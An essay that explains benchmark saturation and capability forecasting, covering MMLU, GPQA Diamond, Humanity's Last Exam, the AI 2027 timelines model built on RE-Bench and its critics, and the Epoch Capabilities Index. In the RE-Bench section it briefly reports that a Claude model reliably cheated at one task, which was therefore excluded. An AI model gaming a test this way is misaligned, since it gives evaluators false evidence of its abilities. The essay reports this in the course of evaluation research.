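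In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme of audits. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart announced verdicts on four more benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". The reviewers didn't have enough information to judge another four.

### Three life histories

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44% when the test came out, and OpenAI reported 86% for GPT-4 two and a half years later, in March 2023. Models were scoring above 90% by January 2026, when *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in which the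 Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors introduce Humanity's Last Exam. The paper cites these scores as a reason for building a harder test.

**GPQA Diamond**, which also has four options per question, appeared at the end of 2023. The first four scores below come from Epoch AI and the last two from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard.

| Model release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
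| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 60% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% |

Corrected for lucky guesses, this is a rise from 13% to 94% in 31 months. The curve in the numerical example makes the same rise in 25 months, so its assumptions imply only slightly faster progress than GPQA Diamond showed.

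The February 2026 score was still the highest on 1 September, when the next ten models were all within 2.3 percentage points of it, or fewer than five questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the test has saturated. Burnham dates the saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after release, which he considers impressive for a benchmark made before today's kind of reasoning model existed.

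**Humanity's Last Exam** came out in January 2025, when the leading models all scored below 10%. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own results, lists 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The April result is the highest on the site's list, just above the 64.5% that Anthropic reported for two newer models in June. Most of the later scores come from models that could use tools, so comparing them with the launch scores somewhat overstates the newer models' gains.

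Scores on the exam may have levelled off because the remaining questions are very hard or because their official answers are wrong, and it is hard to tell which. If the error rates from chemistry and biology held for the whole exam, the real ceiling would be between 71% and 82%, and 65% would be fairly close to it. The missing 35 points are therefore not a reliable measure of what AI still cannot do.

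None of these three tests spent years at its floor after release. GPT-3 was already well above guessing on MMLU, Claude 2 was above guessing on GPQA Diamond, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam passed 50% in about a year. People wrote each test once models were good enough to make it interesting, so most of the years when models would have scored near the floor came before the test existed. The Winograd schemas, by contrast, existed for years before any system could handle them. In both cases, forecasters start to get usable scores only a few years before models reach the ceiling.

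### Sixty benchmarks compared

Three tests are too few to show which features make a benchmark last. Akhtar and colleagues looked for such features statistically. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were well documented, had clear scoring and up-to-date results, and appeared in at least five reports, then added some highly cited benchmarks and others to fill gaps. This gave them 60 text-only benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, size, languages and who wrote the questions.

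Their saturation index compares the lead of the best model over the fifth-best with the uncertainty in that lead:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached 0.7, 14 also reached 0.9.

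Many benchmarks saturate while they are still new. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant, though age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in their analysis of all the properties together.

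The true effect of age is probably larger than this comparison suggests. The sample over-represents benchmarks that developers still report, and developers tend to drop tests that no longer distinguish their models, so it is probably missing many old, thoroughly saturated tests.

Akhtar and colleagues think older tests saturate because developers repeatedly optimise against them, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. A test's age would matter even if no developer had ever looked at it, because models have improved while the questions have stayed the same.

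Several popular safeguards made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, which suggests that secrecy doesn't stop models from mastering a type of question once it is well known. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy may also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping answers out of training data. Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to their being 16 months newer on average.

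Expert curation looks more promising, since benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) as tests that lasted despite long exposure. ARC-AGI is an awkward example, because their conference slides use its first version to illustrate stagnation rather than resistance to saturation. A test that lasts because hardly any model can do it doesn't help someone who wants an early signal.

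Larger tests were also less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. If the best score is 95% and the fifth-best is 91%, the index is 0.78 (high saturation) on a test with 400 questions, but 0.29 (low saturation) on a test with 10,000. Extra questions do help to separate models that are close together, but they don't raise the test's ceiling.

The headline figure of 29 also depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the study's five saturation bands. When they changed the weight given to the number of questions, about 20% stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks compare than of how many are saturated.

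According to the slides, regulators who write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules often can't update it as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. A regulator that needs two years to change a rule might finish just as the replacement benchmark saturates.

### Whether benchmark makers can keep up

Writing harder tests to replace those that saturate quickly is slow and expensive. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, according to Gabor. Burnham recalls that, for GPQA, experts had to review one another's questions and attempt questions from other fields, to confirm, for example, that a chemistry question was hard for a physicist.

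Long tasks cost even more, because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. If a benchmark has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, having two specialists attempt each one takes 3,200 hours. That is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to write the tasks and repeat failed attempts. At $300 an hour, the specialists' time would cost $960,000.

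Models keep improving while a designer builds a benchmark. In the numerical example, the designer starts with tasks on which models score 10%. If the benchmark takes six months to finish, models will score 25% when it is released. If it takes a year, they will score 50%, and if it takes two years, 90%. The writer Nathan Lambert argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers know much better how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

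Burnham and Adamczewski think this pessimism goes too far. On the Epoch AI podcast, they make several replies to the host's complaint that benchmarks now cost millions of dollars and last a year or two:

- Start small. Burnham would publish a few tasks from the hard end of the planned range as a trial balloon. If models solve them, the designers can move on before they have spent six months on the rest. Even a manual test helps, such as giving a coding agent one task and watching how far it gets.
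- Work in parallel. Adamczewski was the main engineer on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, and thinks that three engineers would have finished it much faster. For Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, many mathematicians can write problems at the same time, though Burnham reviews them all himself.
- Use AI to build the tests. Pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubles the speed of his own work, while warning that people are bad at estimating this.
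- Spend more. Knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so larger budgets may be justified. Burnham suggests thinking of the cost as a share of AI companies' revenue.

Burnham also offers a simple way to check whether we are running out of tests. If someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task they actually want done, and it still fails, that task can be made into a benchmark.

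The replies are convincing that people can go on making benchmarks, but less convincing that they can make them fast enough. Halving a one-year project to six months would lower the score at release from 50% to 25% in the example, but if AI also doubled the rate at which models improve, the score would be back at 50%. Some of the work also won't go faster with more people or more AI. Burnham says that the bottleneck for the mathematics collection is thinking of problems, because each one must be unsolved, interesting and possible to check automatically, and that AI systems aren't very good at finding such problems.

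A test that saturates on release may still be informative, as Burnham argues, but it gives a forecaster only one date, which isn't enough to show a trend. A series of small, quickly built tests gives many dates, but each is for a different set of tasks, chosen to be slightly too hard for current models. Until someone puts those tests on a common scale, a forecaster can see that models keep passing them but not how much ability each test requires.

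## How is the saturation of a single benchmark turned into a forecast?

A forecaster with only one benchmark can plot its best scores over time, fit a curve to them and read off the date when the curve reaches a chosen target. That date is a forecast about the test. To forecast an event in the world, such as AI taking over AI research, the forecaster also has to estimate how far a system that aces the test would still be from causing the event.

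### Fitting the curve

The first step is to decide which scores to use. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) keeps only the frontier, which means it drops any model that scored lower than an earlier one. Small, cheap models released later would otherwise drag the curve down. It then fits a logistic curve to the models that remain:

*y* = σ(*ax* + *b*)

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, *x* is the model's release date or some other input, and *a* sets how fast the score climbs. The score reaches 50% where *x* equals −*b*/*a*. The paper compared versions of this method on six older benchmarks, including GPQA, and applied the best one to three tests of AI agents.

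The other common choice for *x* is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A forecaster who plots scores against time assumes that companies will keep adding compute and improving their methods at the same rate as before. Using compute instead avoids part of that assumption, but it gives a date only if the forecaster also predicts how fast compute will grow.

The formula also has a ceiling of 100% built into it. For a different ceiling, *L*, it's easiest to rearrange the curve into a straight line:

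ln(score / (*L* − score)) = *at* + *b*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *t* is time. The forecaster picks a value for *L*, converts each score with the left-hand side, draws the best straight line through the results and extends it to the target. The trouble is picking *L*. Akhtar and colleagues note that reliable estimates of benchmark ceilings are rarely available, and the audits of FrontierMath found a ceiling far below 100% only after models had become good at it.

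The curve doesn't have to be logistic either. Krakauer compares logistic fits with alternatives, including a straight line, and says the problem with the data is the small sample.

### The same early scores with three ceilings

Suppose a new benchmark has 100 questions, and the best model scores 3% in January 2030, 5% a year later, then 7% and 11%. The table shows the curves the straight-line method gives for three ceilings.

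| January of | Actual best score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 65% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2031 | 5% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2032 | 7% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 2033 | 11% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2035 | not yet known | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| 2037 | not yet known | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| **Reaches 60% in** | | July 2038 | September 2041 | never |

All three curves pass within a third of a question of every actual score, so there is no reason to prefer one based on fit. Two more years of results wouldn't help much, because the curves are still only about two points apart in 2035. They separate clearly around 2037, when the score is approaching or past half of its ceiling. By then the earliest of the three forecast dates is only 18 months away.

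Luck matters too, even for someone who knows the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, if the first model had got two questions right instead of three, the forecast would be March 2037. If it had got four right, the forecast would be January 2040. (Other ways of fitting the curve give less weight to the lowest scores, but they then have even fewer data to work with.)

David Owen's 2024 study of benchmark predictability found the same difficulty in real data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite it as evidence that scores follow a rough S-shape, both over time and against compute, but are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve. They expect early estimates to be biased as well as noisy, because their statistical model probably overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty when nearly all its scores lie on the flat early part of the curve.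 A forecaster who relied on that estimate would predict saturation too late.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

The influential paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) went further and suggested that some scores couldn't be extrapolated at all. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On such tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then improve sharply. By definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability by extending a curve through the smaller models' results.

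In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. As with the marking criteria in GDP.pdf, an answer may earn credit only if every token in it (a word or part of one) is right, so steady improvement on single tokens shows up as a sudden rise in the score. When they replotted results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct tokens, most of the curves were smooth. They also deliberately produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks.

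Later work has only partly supported Schaeffer and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, disputes that the jumps disappear when the measure changes. It also objects to their finding that, across a large collection of tasks, emergence appeared under few scoring rules. Their cut-off for counting a result as emergent was so strict that they were bound to find few cases. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that an S-shaped score curve proves nothing about what happens inside a model, but reports abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

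Schaeffer and colleagues made the more useful point for forecasting, which is that a developer who records the probability of correct answers can see progress while the published score is still zero. But outsiders often can't get those probabilities. And to predict when whole answers will start to be right, a forecaster still has to work out how a smooth curve for single tokens translates into accuracy on whole answers.

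### From a saturated test to an event

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the best-known attempt to use a benchmark to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It was the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Forecasters at another group, FutureSearch, supplied their own estimates.

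Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. One extends the trend in time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, and the other starts from a benchmark. Lifland gave the benchmark method more weight because it separately accounts for the differences between the benchmark and real work.

The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A typical task is to make a piece of training code run faster. Scores are continuous, so partial progress counts. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when only the best of its several attempts counted.

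Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed at it by luck if it tried often enough, and another because Claude reliably cheated at it.

The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. To estimate when scores would reach that level, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 2.0, give or take 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

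The ceiling was a guess, and arguably a high one. METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores averaged 1.67 across all seven original tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic say that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the forecast saturation date by about half a year, so a ceiling of 1.67 would have made the date somewhat more than half a year later.

They then listed what a system that saturates RE-Bench might still be unable to do. Each milestone in the table includes the ones above it. The estimates are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

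| Gap | What the system must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
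| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this cheaply, and 30 times as fast as people | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the time-horizon gap runs from 2 months to 144.

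A simulation turned the months into dates. It drew a size for each gap from the forecaster's range, with some correlation, so large gaps tended to occur together. It sped progress up as AI began to help with AI research. In Lifland's median case, the speedup for algorithms reached a factor of 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrived. The simulation slowed the growth of compute from 2029, on the view that companies couldn't keep raising their spending so fast. Finally, it subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than they have released.

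The resulting medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% range ran from the end of 2025 to beyond 2050. He revised the model in May 2025 after criticism, and his median moved to March 2030. More than half of that delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

### How much of the answer comes from the gaps

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It starts with the ceiling. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling that best fitted the RE-Bench scores, the curve levelled off almost at once, as if models had already nearly reached their maximum. Titotal doesn't believe that either, but the result shows that scores alone can't locate a ceiling until they are clearly past the steepest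 part of the curve, as in the invented example. Lifland and Jurkovic had checked ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 and found little difference, but all of those are above their target of 1.5, which a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach.

Titotal then found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. The fit gave an 80% range for saturation from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Titotal later acknowledged that the forecast had published these ranges, but a reader could easily have assumed they came from the curve.

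Lifland's median forecast was that RE-Bench would be saturated about 22 months after the start of the simulation. The gaps he estimated between saturation and a superhuman coder added 42.5 months, roughly two thirds of the total before any speed-up from AI. Titotal's main objection to the gaps is that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them.

Lifland's estimate for feedback loops is a fair example of how the guesses were made. He guessed that removing the repeated attempts allowed on RE-Bench would set models back 1 to 18 months, and that this covers 5 to 50% of the difficulty of working without feedback. He also guessed that a system that can handle month-long projects would already have overcome 50 to 90% of that difficulty. An AI model, o3-mini, combined these guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought seemed roughly right.

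The forecast depends heavily on such judgments. FutureSearch used the same range as Lifland for the date of RE-Bench saturation, which *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* treats as a rough point of agreement, but its median forecast for superhuman coding was about four years later than his. FutureSearch put the feedback gap at 18 months, compared with Lifland's 6, partly because AI agents had checked their scores on RE-Bench 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about 3 times. An agent that relies so heavily on a running score may do much worse on work that has none.

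The assumed help from AI matters about as much. When titotal ran Lifland's original simulation without it, the median moved four years later.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that they should have explained more clearly that the saturation dates included manual adjustments, and that perhaps RE-Bench should not be in the model. But they defended using judgment, because reference solutions to the RE-Bench tasks already scored 1.0 and they saw no sense in giving weight to a curve that stopped at 0.5. They also argued that a forecast has to include every factor that matters, even those without data yet. They still considered the model the least bad one available and superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

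The defence works for the ceiling, since a forecaster who knows that 1.0 is achievable should use that knowledge. It is weaker for the gaps. Leaving them out would have been worse, because it would have set them all to zero, but the decimal points and the simulation made rough guesses look more precise than they were. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a forecast's calculations must match past data, and that titotal sometimes demands too much.

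*Comments on AI 2027* discusses a different objection, that people are bad at listing what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI crosses the ones on their list. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal than RE-Bench is, but concedes that people once thought mastering chess would require general intelligence. The last row of Lifland and Jurkovic's list allows for gaps they missed, but one can only guess how large those are.

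### What replaced RE-Bench

By 2026, the AI Futures Project had dropped RE-Bench from its method. Its next model instead estimated when METR's time-horizon measurements would reach the level of an "automated coder", a system so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder, so forecast dates for the two are not directly comparable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

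Other people could still get much later dates from the same starting point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used a simplified version with deliberately conservative assumptions and predicted that AI would be doing more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, since it's unclear what length of task, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other quantities to extrapolate, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

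months until automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Forecasters had a precise score from RE-Bench but had to guess what it meant for real work. Uplift has a clear meaning and is much closer to the event, so they have fewer gaps to fill by guessing, but nobody knows today's uplift very accurately. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and a starting value of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI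 to help them were less willing to take part.

After weighing all three methods and other considerations, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for an automated coder, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than if the estimates were independent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had overruled the 2025 model's median of December 2028 and given 2030 as his overall median, to allow for unknown problems. He was later glad he had, because he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

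Three months later the forecasts changed again, this time because of a direct estimate of the speed of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

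They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A few simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also filtered the simulated histories from their August model, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Filtering like this can update a model whose predictions have just proved badly wrong, but it can't show whether the model was right to begin with. They say they reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

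Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter research tasks than such forecasts imply. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepts METR's findings but thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli mainly disagrees with the step from automating AI research to automating the rest of that work. That step may depend on collecting data in many other fields, which could take a long time however good AI becomes at AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence about how long.

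## Can many short-lived benchmarks be joined into one long scale?

Forecasters using RE-Bench had to rely on judgment for everything beyond the benchmark's ceiling. Ho and colleagues tried to keep benchmark data useful for longer by joining tests together. Some models have usually taken both an old test and a harder one before the old one saturates, and their scores show how much harder the second test is. A weak model that took only the first test and a strong model that took only the second can then go on the same scale. Epoch AI maintains a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks.

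### Linking an easy test to a hard one

The method uses the same logistic curve as before, but gives every model its own capability and every benchmark its own difficulty and slope:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The letters m and b stand for the model and the benchmark. As before, a score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty.

The example below uses three real models and two real tests to show how the linking works. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains much harder competition problems. The scores come from Epoch AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column uses an assumed slope of 1 for both tests and an assumed difficulty of 0 for GSM8K.

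| Model | GSM8K (easy) | OTIS Mock AIME (hard) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | no score | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | no score | 87% | 6.8 |

Llama 2-7B's score of 17% on GSM8K puts it 1.6 units below that test's difficulty, and GPT-4o mini's 91% puts it 2.3 units above. GPT-4o mini scored 7% on the competition problems, which puts it 2.6 units below their difficulty, so they are 4.9 units harder than GSM8K. GPT-5 is 1.9 units above the competition problems, and therefore 6.8 above GSM8K. The method thus puts 8.4 units between Llama 2-7B and GPT-5, although the two models have no test in common. It also predicts that GPT-5 would score 99.9% on GSM8K and that Llama 2-7B would score 0.2% on the competition problems.

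In this example, the link between the two tests depends entirely on GPT-4o mini's 7%. If it had scored 5%, GPT-5's capability would be about 0.4 units higher. With more models in common, the link would depend less on any one score, and the slopes could be estimated instead of assumed. An early version of the ECI put these three models at 98, 126 and 150. The first gap is larger than the second on that scale but smaller in the table, so equal slopes were evidently a poor assumption for these two tests.

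Scores alone can't set the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

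A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the total squared error as small as possible:

total error = Σ (actual score − predicted score)²

The sum runs over every score in the data, and a small penalty discourages extreme values. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 unknowns from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been run on every benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks together.

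### Half a unit of progress a year

The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. Even so, the capability of models that set a new record on release rose roughly in a straight line from 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. Across 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median was 0.54. The estimate depends more on the period chosen. When Ho and colleagues added their sparse data from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42.

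To give the capability units some meaning, they compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

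The fitted relationship is:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The paper's text gives a doubling time of around 5 months for time horizons, but a footnote gives about 4, which is right. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, in a year, so it doubles every 4.1 months. The interval for the yearly gain implies a doubling time of between 3.4 and 5.0 months, so "around 5" corresponds to the slowest rate in the range.

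Ho and colleagues then extended the line three years, to October 2028, and got a capability of about 4.4. GPT-5's is 2.65, so the increase would be roughly twice the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They translated the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula, which gives minutes, produces 17 weeks only if the capability is nearer 4.5 and each week has 168 hours. That is about 70 working weeks of 40 hours, so a reader who took the 17 weeks to be working time would underestimate the forecast by a factor of four.

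They call this a naive forecast because it ignores whatever drives the trend. To test the method on past data, they redrew the line using only models released before September 2024. The new line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately chosen an unfavorable cutoff, just before the release of the first reasoning models, which set every later record in their data.

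### Why the difficulty of a new benchmark is poorly known

A scale like this is most useful to forecasters if it shows how far ahead the hardest tests lie, but the method has the least information about those tests.

Suppose the best model scores 1% on a new benchmark. That puts the benchmark's difficulty 4.6/α units above the model's capability, but there are no middling scores from which to estimate the slope, α. Models will reach 50% in about two years if α is 4, as in the earlier numerical example, but will take more than four years if α is 2.

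Minimising the squared error makes this worse, because small differences near the floor add almost nothing to it. With a slope of 4, raising the difficulty by another 0.58 units lowers the predicted score from 1% to 0.1%. That makes the benchmark look a year further away but changes the prediction by less than one percentage point, well within the method's typical error of about ten points. The overestimates that Ho and colleagues suspect can arise in this way.

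Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the ECI. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that estimates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. This version assumes that scores vary less at random near 0% and 100%, so small differences there count for more. But it still can't find the slope of a benchmark that every model fails.

The slope also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty on the ECI. Models need to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

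### How soon a speed-up would show

If AI began to speed up AI research, capability on the joined scale should start to rise faster. Ho and colleagues suggest in their summary of the paper that this acceleration could serve as an early warning.

They tested the idea on simulated data, in which models improve steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. Each model has scores on only a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program uses only these scores to estimate the models' capabilities, then fits a line with one bend to the estimates. If the line is sufficiently steeper after the bend, the program reports an acceleration.

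With moderate noise, the program detected the doubling within two to three months if every model had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models had sped up.

The program also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If a regulator ran it in ten situations, one of which contained a real acceleration, it would probably find the real one, but it would also raise three or four false alarms. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation.

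If progress has doubled in speed, models will make six months' worth of progress at the old rate during a three-month delay. The three months also begin only after companies release the faster-improving models and somebody tests them, so the full delay is longer.

On real scores, the program found that capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, or 1.95 times as fast. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the largest acceleration in the data would not have triggered one. The paper came out in December 2025, about 20 months after the change. Nobody was running the method in 2024, so we don't know how soon it would have shown the acceleration.

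### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI has since confirmed the change of pace with more data. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the record on the ECI had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, it had risen by 6 points a year. These are some of the records:

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
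| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last score, for Claude Fable 5.2, beat the previous record by five points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The September trend implied a score of about 168 for a record model released in early November, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but note that this is only one data point.

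The record is also ahead of the forecast, which puts capability at 4.4 in October 2028. The two models that fix the ECI scale are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points and a capability of 4.4 is about 192. At 14 points a year from the current record, models would reach 192 around February 2028, eight months early. This estimate relies on a rough conversion between two versions of the scale and starts from an unusually high score.

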